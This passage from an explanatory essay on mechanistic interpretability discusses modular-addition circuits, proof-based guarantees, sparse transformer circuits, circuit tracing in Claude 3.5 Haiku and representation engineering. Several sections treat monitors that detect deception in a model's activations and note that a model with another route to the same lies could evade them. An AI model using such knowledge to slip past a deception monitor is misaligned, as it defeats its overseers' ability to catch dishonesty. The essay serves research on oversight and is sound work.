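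The alternative method, called the "pizza", takes the midpoint between two numbers on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 9 and 5, which add up to 2, lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this line through the center, like a cut through a pizza, so the network only has to recognize the line. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center of the clock. For example, 4 and 10 add up to 2, while 0 and 6 add up to 6, but both pairs have the same midpoint. A network can reduce this problem by using several circles on which the numbers are arranged differently.

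Someone who had explained one network by the clock method could therefore be wrong to explain another the same way, even if it gives the same answers. One way to settle such doubts is to use the explanation to prove that the network performs well. Trying every input would prove this easily, since a network for a twelve-hour clock has only 144 of them. The challenge is to use the explanation to reach the proof with less work.

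In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and two colleagues used an explanation of how networks work to guarantee a minimum accuracy. They studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and concentrated on networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their explanation let them guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it would take to try every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, though these had looked convincing.

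Researchers explaining the pizza method had previously treated one layer of neurons as a step that gives the right result, without explaining how. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. They could then put an upper limit on the error in that step without checking every input.

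These derivations of trained networks' overall behavior hold for every input, not just a sample. But the tasks have exact mathematical answers, which the researchers knew beforehand. Nobody has a comparable definition of what a language model should say, so it is unclear what an equivalent proof would have to show.

### Circuits in sparse language models

Research on language models explains one behavior at a time. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this easier by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

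The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of about 86% on typical examples while every other component was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found by the same method in ordinary models that predicted Python equally well.

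The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list is closed with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and two brackets are used if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. In ten units of text, a simple list has one opening bracket, for an average of 0.1, and a list inside a list has two, for an average of 0.2. But if the text is 40 units long, two opening brackets average only 0.05, which is lower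 than the average for the short simple list.

This explanation predicts that the model will misclassify a long nested list as a simple one, and it does. The researchers could also make the model err by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Supporters of the bottom-up program hope for this kind of result, in which researchers use the parts of a network to predict a failure they have not yet seen.

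The explanation of the bracket circuit is still partial, and it covers only one behavior. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The components in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified circuit uses four. The researchers also left another 59 components out of their description. They think it would be hard to find this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

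### Testing whether a circuit is the real one

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation. The model could still do a task when they fixed everything outside the task's circuit at its average value, and it did much worse when they removed only the circuit. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task on the examples they used.

Neither result guarantees that a circuit works the way the researchers describe. A neuron that matters only in rare cases, like the third neuron added to the difference network, looks unnecessary in this test. The researchers could also be right about which components matter but wrong about what those components do. For example, if the neuron for the type of quotation mark also carried information about the text's length, and the model used it, the circuit would pass both ablation tests even though the description of that neuron was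 incomplete.

Causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is designed to catch this kind of mistake. A researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a neuron carries only the type of quotation mark, the model should do as well as before when the neuron's activation comes from any other program, long or short, with the same type of mark. If the model does worse, the neuron carries something that the explanation leaves out. Gao and colleagues say they need some version of this test to be fully confident in their circuits. Even a circuit that passes may behave differently on inputs outside the sample.

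It is also unclear whether results from sparse models apply to the models people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's activations and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

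*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It also reports that, counting the zeros, a large fraction of all the weights have an explanation. This second claim is much less impressive, because in a model where 99.9% of the weights are zero, those weights count as explained without any analysis. Explaining weights one at a time also does not by itself explain what the model does with them together.

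Researchers have made similar progress on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how the network plans where to push them. Separate groups of activations stand for moves in different directions, such as down and right. When several directions are active for the same square, the network subtracts each one from the others, so that the strongest is selected. The paper claims a better combination of completeness and complexity than any earlier explanation known to its researchers, but calls the result a partial reverse-engineering.

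### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a second network to replace the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret. They then drew a graph of how the features affected one another as the model responded to a particular prompt.

In one example, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model computed the state as an intermediate step.

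The features don't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the researchers add error terms to make up the difference. If an activation is 1 and the features account for 0.8 of it, the error term is 0.2, and nobody knows what that 0.2 represents. With the error terms included, the graph matches the model's output for that prompt even if the features are poor, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. The California experiment is better evidence because it could have failed.

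Gao and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't fully explain why an attention head moves information from one word rather than another. They add that the connections between features are noisy when researchers look at the whole model at once, so they have to make a separate graph for each prompt.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples, like Mendel's traits, are cases where the method worked, so we can't use them to estimate how well it would work on a prompt chosen at random.

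The table below shows what kind of result researchers have for each network.

| Network | What they explained | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| AlgZoo, 10 and 32 weights | How often it is right | Derivation of overall behavior |
| AlgZoo, 432 weights | How some neurons track the largest numbers | Partial explanation |
| Random networks | Average output and rare events | Derivation, but of nothing learned |
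| Group-operation networks | Minimum accuracy over all inputs | Derivation, for some of the networks |
| Weight-sparse language models | A few simple choices in Python code | Partial explanation |
| Sokoban network | Parts of how it plans | Partial explanation |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Some steps behind individual answers | Partial explanation |

### A chip that people already understood

These methods are hard to judge on a language model because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games. They simulated the chip and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviors.

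Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games would still start. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. The chip's parts do things like add numbers and store them, and a game fails if it needs a part that is missing, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has special transistors for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods they tried had found interesting patterns but had not revealed how the chip processes information.

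Critics can object that brains aren't designed like chips, and that a single transistor is the wrong unit to study. Starting a video game is also a very complicated behavior, and an experimenter might have learned much more by studying single instructions, such as adding two numbers. The tasks with quotation marks and brackets are closer to these single instructions. These criticisms are fair, but they partly support Jonas and Kording, since an experimenter needs to know something about how the chip works before choosing the right units and behaviors. Researchers have the same problem when they choose features in a neural network.

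The study casts doubt on whether removing parts one at a time would lead anyone to explain the chip by its transistors. It doesn't count against epistemic reductionism, because engineers can explain everything the chip does by its transistors. They do it in stages, from transistors to simple logical operations, and from those to units that add and store numbers.

Researchers can check interpretability methods in a similar way. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a task that GPT-2 does by a partly known mechanism. The model reads that something lasted from the year 1732 to 17–, and has to complete the second year with a number greater than 32. This check is weaker than the one on the chip, because nobody has the complete design of GPT-2 to compare with the result.

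## Which of the theses do bottom-up programs need?

Gao and colleagues could explain why their model misjudges long lists while leaving nearly everything else about it unexplained. Guaranteeing that a model will never do anything dangerous requires explaining more of it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose, and guarantees require more precision than monitoring or steering.

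Supporters of the bottom-up program have at least four goals. They may want to guarantee that a network hides no dangerous behavior, diagnose a behavior someone has already seen, monitor a network for one internal state, or learn things that will still hold for future models. For each goal, the table gives the weakest version of each thesis that seems to be enough, and anything else that has to be true.

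| Goal | Ontological | Methodological | Epistemic | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The list of parts is complete, including the program around the network | Any method that leaves no part out | The parts imply a limit on the behavior for every allowed input | A definition of "dangerous" |
| Diagnosis | This one behavior came from the parts and the input | Taking the network apart helps with this behavior | Some parts explain why this happened instead of something else | The rest of the network can stay as it is |
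| Monitoring | The state makes a difference to the activations measured | Looking inside is useful | None, while the measurement keeps matching the state | Examples in which people know whether the state is present |
| Knowledge that carries over | Each network is nothing but its parts | Any method that lets people compare networks | Some recurring pattern explains behavior in each network | Types shared between networks |

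### A guarantee

A guarantee covers every part of a network and every input it might receive, so it seems to need a complete explanation. Strictly, it needs only a limit on what the parts can do. Take the difference network with its third neuron:

relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) + 50 relu(x₁ − 9)

Suppose both inputs always lie between 0 and 10. The third neuron adds at most 50 and each of the others adds at most 10, so the output can't exceed 70. If only outputs above 100 are dangerous, this proves the network safe for these inputs, and the proof doesn't require knowing what any neuron is for.

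But these limits are loose. The first two neurons are never active at the same time, so together they add at most 10. Someone who doesn't know this overestimates their contribution by a factor of two. In a network with 50 layers, the same mistake in every layer would make the final limit too high by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, and the guarantee would be worthless. Explanations help because they show which worst cases can't occur together. A guarantee doesn't in principle require a complete explanation, but for a large network, a useful guarantee would probably require an explanation of most of the network and a limit on the rest.

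The explanation also has to be right, and people are bad at judging this by how convincing it sounds. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same model and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, though both explanations had appeared valid. They consider compact proofs a promising remedy. For example, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and their colleagues derived accuracy guarantees from an explanation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof gives a weak guarantee or none.

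A guarantee is also the goal that relies most on ontological reductionism, because an incomplete list of parts could leave out the dangerous one. The parts of a bare network are easy to list, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, people normally deal with a system, in which other software may choose among the network's answers, give it tools or connect it to other networks. Suppose someone has proved that a model gives a dangerous answer at most once in 100,000 tries. If the surrounding program asks for 1,000 answers and acts on the one that scores highest on some test, a dangerous answer could be among them about 1% of the time, and the test might favor it. The proof would still be correct about the model, but people would want a guarantee about the whole system.

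This goal is also the best argument for working only at the lowest level, because explanations in terms of features usually leave part of the computation unexplained, like the error terms in the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that part could be dangerous. A guarantee limits what researchers may ignore, but they can still choose the level at which they work, because they can account for every weight without studying the weights one at a time. ARC's researchers did so when they used symmetries to shorten their analysis of the network with 32 weights.

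### A diagnosis

Given the inputs 10 and 0, the three-neuron network outputs 60 instead of 10. If a researcher removes the third neuron, the output falls to 10. She has found the cause of the error without needing to know how the other two neurons compute a difference. Morgan's group reasoned the same way when they traced a difference between two flies to a difference in one gene.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the real example of CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the picture as a phone. A tool that highlights the important part of the picture would point to the label, but this wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that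 respond to both images and text. This makes the error easy to understand, even for someone who doesn't know how CLIP recognizes an apple.

So a local explanation is enough for a diagnosis, provided nobody generalizes it too far, for example by assuming that the same behavior always has the same cause. Some peas are wrinkled without the usual insertion, so that assumption is wrong. A correct diagnosis of one error explains that token, and showing that it holds for the type takes further work.

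Another way is to go straight from diagnosis to repair. Someone who deletes the third neuron assumes that the network doesn't need it for anything else. That is a claim about the background, which the diagnosis left unexplained. An assumption of this kind failed for Bushnaq and colleagues when their edit for emoticons had side effects elsewhere. Robert's warning about fixed backgrounds also applies, since the neuron might matter only in combination with something that never varied in the tests.

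### A monitor

A monitor checks a network's activations for signs of one state, such as an intention to deceive. The state supervenes on the network and its surroundings, but a monitor measures only some of the activations, so it needs the state to supervene, at least nearly always, on those. Suppose a monitor measures only the first neuron of the difference network, relu(x₁ − x₂). This neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, and also when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so the monitor can't detect whether the inputs differ, although the whole network can.

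It's less obvious that monitoring needs an explanation. A sailor can use a falling barometer to predict a storm without knowing what connects the two. Similarly, a probe that has been right about thousands of examples is useful as long as new cases resemble those examples, even if nobody knows why it works.

An explanation becomes valuable when future cases may differ from those already studied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting activations from a different input. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for Texas with those for California,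 the model answered as if Dallas were in California, which is evidence for the other two conditions.

Evidence that a network uses a state is a reason to expect a monitor for that state to keep working. If the network has to represent the truth to lie about it, a monitor for that representation should still work when the lies are on a new subject. The monitor may fail if the network has a second way of producing the same lies, just as some networks have more than one way of doing modular addition.

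Even a good monitor makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how people use the alarms. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it will catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. This helps a lot if someone can check about 10,000 answers but not a million. But punishing everyone whose answer was flagged would be very wrong, because nearly all of those answers are honest. Nor does the absence of an alarm guarantee that an answer is honest, since the monitor misses one deceptive answer.

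### Knowledge that carries over

Future models will have different weights, so findings about particular weights in current models will not apply to them directly. Research on current models can help with future ones only if the two have something in common. He, Achterberg and colleagues list a version of this, that features and circuits are universal across models, among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

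Kästner and Crook give two reasons to expect some overlap. They cite a principle from Cao and Yamins that implies that systems able to do a complex task efficiently should come to work in similar ways. They also note that developers increasingly choose similar architectures, which limits the kinds of structure that training can produce.

The clock and the pizza overlap at a different level than one might expect. Knowledge of the clock circuit doesn't carry over to a pizza network, but the fact that the numbers lie around a circle does. Mendel's ratio likewise carried over from one trait to another. So knowledge carries over only where there are shared types, but these can be above the level of circuits, even if they are multiply realized at lower levels.

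Shared types also have to be more than a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi urge researchers to look for universal principles of neural networks, and they illustrate the difference between a law and an accident. All gases expand when heated at constant pressure, so a gas that nobody has heated yet will do the same. But even if every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, we can't infer that the next member will be. A feature that appears in every current model could reflect a law or an accident. If it appears because developers all use similar architectures, it may vanish when they change the architecture. Kästner and Crook's second reason for optimism is therefore weak for anyone who, like Gao, expects future systems to be very different.

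A research method might carry over from one system to another even if no mechanism does, but the systems would still have to share a type. Geneticists could use Morgan's method of mapping fly genes on many other organisms because those organisms also have paired chromosomes that swap segments. Similarly, a method for finding features will carry over only to networks that have features of the kind it detects.

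### Explanatory Optimism

To set out their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine two sets of concepts, those a machine uses and those a human can already understand. Concepts in both sets pose no special difficulty. People may be able to learn some of the machine's other concepts, given effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that no human can learn alien concepts.

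The principle is roughly that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for such a network's behavior, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, this is true of most of the network's important behavior. Both forms apply only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class". Defining these classes is left to others, and until someone does so, it is hard to tell which networks the principle covers.

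They argue that the field needs the principle because it isn't clear how research can proceed if researchers can't understand most of a network's concepts. They don't argue that the principle is true, but ask other researchers to state it precisely and then prove or refute it. They add that a convincing refutation of even the weak form should make people in the field consider working on something else.

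They argue for a different claim, that networks contain explanations for researchers to extract. A longer version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper borrows an argument philosophers use to defend science, that it would be a miracle if scientific theories made so many correct new predictions without being at least roughly true. Networks also make correct predictions about new cases, so what happens inside them probably corresponds to something real. This may well be right, but it doesn't support Explanatory Optimism, since the explanations could be as incomprehensible to us as the account of the pianist's fingers in Thomas Nagel's example.

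Ayonrinde and Jaburi then use the argument a second time. They think that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer of a network, it would be a near miracle for that explanation not to be roughly the network's own. Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations for one network. This is a reason to doubt the argument, because it shows that such a match doesn't take a miracle, at least in a small network.

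Partial success may not need even the weak principle. If people could understand only a tenth of the important mechanisms in a model, most attempts at diagnosis would fail, but the successful ones would still be worth having. Similarly, biologists would have kept studying peas even if they had been able to explain only one of Mendel's seven traits.

The best case for needing "most" comes from how Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation. It has to run step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. If an explanation has ten steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of being understandable, the chance that people can understand all of it is about 35%. If the chance for each step is 50%, the overall chance is less than 0.1%. A moderate number of alien concepts could therefore prevent people from fully understanding nearly any long explanation.

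But explanations with gaps are often good enough. They can meet three of the four goals, even though the definition rules them out. Mendel explained his ratios without knowing anything about how alleles affect seeds. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku also contain gaps, but the California experiment still worked.

Each goal seems to require its own, narrower optimism about what people can understand. For a diagnosis, people have to be able to understand the cause of the behavior in question. For a monitor, they have to understand the state they are watching for, but not the rest of the network. Knowledge that carries over requires some recurring patterns that people can grasp. A guarantee requires the most derivation but may depend the least on human comprehension. It might not require any understanding of the network's concepts, because a computer could derive a limit from the weights and a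 second program could check the derivation. People would have to understand only what the programs had proved.

These more modest hopes could still fail in the cases that matter. For example, people might understand a tenth of a model's mechanisms while all the dangerous ones are in the other nine tenths.

Kästner and Crook are less worried about alien concepts, because scientists can invent new ones. For example, researchers studying the image model InceptionV1 borrowed the idea of a "motif" from systems biology for patterns of connections that recur across a network. Geneticists likewise had to invent the idea of linked genes to explain their crosses. Kästner and Crook conclude only that the attempt is worth making, which is about as much as such examples can support.

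### Representation engineering

Representation engineering is the best-known top-down rival to this work. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Representation Engineering* and centered their analysis on representations instead of neurons or circuits. One coauthor, Dan Hendrycks, later joined Laura Hiscott in writing the commentary against mechanistic interpretability.

They accept ontological reductionism, granting that a network's representations derive from interactions among its neurons, just as one could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters or understand a program from the instructions the processor runs. But they deny that studying these things at the lower level is always useful. In their view, representation engineering is no more a branch of mechanistic interpretability than biology is a branch of chemistry. They still want people to work on both,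 and to build "staircases" between the top level and the bottom.

The disagreement is also about epistemic reductionism. Zou and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can fully explain a neural network in terms of circuits, "even in principle", partly because networks keep working when researchers remove whole layers. This doesn't contradict their remark that representations derive from neurons, because one thing can derive from another without being explained by it, and circuits are only one way of grouping neurons.

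In their method, the researcher writes prompts that bring out a concept, for example by asking the model to consider how honest a piece of text is. She records the activations, then looks for a direction that separates texts with more of the concept from texts with less. In a simple version that Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, she tells the model to be honest in some prompts and to lie in others, and subtracts one set of activations from the other.

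Suppose she records two neurons. Their average activations are (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 2) for dishonest ones, so the difference is (2, −1). She can score any new activation (a, b) by calculating

2a − b

The honest average scores 5 and the dishonest average scores 0. A new answer with the activation (1.5, 2) scores 1, so it looks dishonest. To make the model more honest, she can add the difference to the activation, which gives (3.5, 1) and a score of 6. She has learned nothing about how the network arrived at 1.5 and 2, or what later layers do with them.

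This is often enough. Using directions found this way, Zou and colleagues picked the more probable of two described events 92.6% of the time and the riskier of two 90.7% of the time. They also raised a model's score on a truthfulness test by 18.1 percentage points. A researcher who wants to monitor a single state may not need to decompose the network any further.

Like any probe, the method can pick up a superficial feature that its examples happen to share. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs, which used only a few examples each, did much worse than average for this reason. Combining concepts is also difficult, because features that share neurons can interfere with one another, as the three arrows did. Wehner and colleagues, who reviewed more than 130 papers, conclude that the method must still get better at controlling several concepts at once, producing long texts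 and handling unfamiliar inputs before people can rely on it in practice.

The boundary between the two programs has since become less clear. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), another survey, still contrasts the approach with attempts to break a network into individual units. But Wehner and colleagues include methods that first learn many features without being told what to look for, then pick out the one for the desired concept. The first step is ordinary bottom-up work. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability anyway, because they define the field by how researchers combine their methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field more narrowly, excluding research that finds concepts without tracing causes step by step, though they think such research may be just as useful.

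### Working on several levels

Kästner and Crook mainly criticize researchers for applying one tool at a time, each to its own problem, which they call "divide and conquer". This approach can show which part of a picture mattered for one decision, but the results don't together explain how the system works. They recommend that researchers, like biologists, coordinate several strategies and go back and forth between studying what a system does and what its parts do.

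Their main example is a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects curves. The researchers who found it first generated the images that most activated each neuron and used them to sort the neurons into families. They then traced the connections backward from the curve detectors to find their inputs. Early neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and the curve detectors combine lines and smaller curves.

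To check whether these neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images. The neurons responded to a curve whatever its color and whether or not the shape was filled in. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it behaved much like the original. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

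No single level would have been enough for this. The pictures that excite a neuron suggest what it does, the connections show how it does it, and the artificial images tested a claim about behavior. The research is reductionist in the sense that it explains a whole by its parts. Kästner and Crook also say that people can benefit from such work without explaining a model all the way down to its weights. They admit that the work takes a great deal of time and money and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

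He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from neuroscience, using three levels proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. The top level is what a system computes and why, the middle level is the procedure it follows, and the bottom level is the hardware or tissue that carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may do this by adding decimal digits and carrying, and it may be made of gears or chips.

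Knowledge at one level narrows the possibilities at the others. Someone who knows both that a network computes exclusive-or and that no single ReLU neuron can do this knows to look for at least two neurons, which she couldn't infer from either fact alone.

He and colleagues apply the scheme to deception. At the bottom, researchers can ask which parts of a model contribute to a lie. In the middle, they can ask how it represents the truth and the intention to deceive. At the top, they have to say what counts as a lie and when lying would serve the model's purpose. They observe that most research has been at the bottom and much less at the top. This neglect would matter especially for two of the four goals, because without a definition of lying, nobody can tell whether a monitor for lies is right, and a guarantee that a model never lies has no clear meaning.

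### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Supporters of the bottom-up program can reply that a researcher who starts with a concept will find, at best, that concept. To look for honesty, Zou and colleagues had to put the word into their prompts. They point out that their method works with unlabelled examples, so people's mistaken labels can't bias it, and that this could help find representations that go beyond human knowledge. But someone still has to choose the word, so researchers can't write a prompt about a model's most dangerous habit if nobody has imagined it.

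Methods that don't examine components can also find such things. Keane, for example, learned something unexpected about the AlgZoo network with 432 weights just by changing its inputs. Work on components also starts with expectations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. The autoencoder could miss a feature of some other kind.

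CLIP supports a weaker version of the reply. According to Kästner and Crook, nobody could have foreseen from ordinary reliability tests that CLIP would confuse apples and phones, but someone who knew about the neurons could easily have predicted it. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what routine tests would miss, but not that looking inside is the only way to find it, since anyone who stuck a label on an apple would quickly have made the same discovery.

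The bottom-up program needs only the weaker version, because it requires only that taking networks apart be fruitful. The three-neuron network illustrates the advantage of doing so. Someone who tests it with inputs from 0 to 9 will never learn that the third neuron matters, but anyone who lists the neurons will see it at once. A list of 30 million features would also include it, but someone would still have to notice it.
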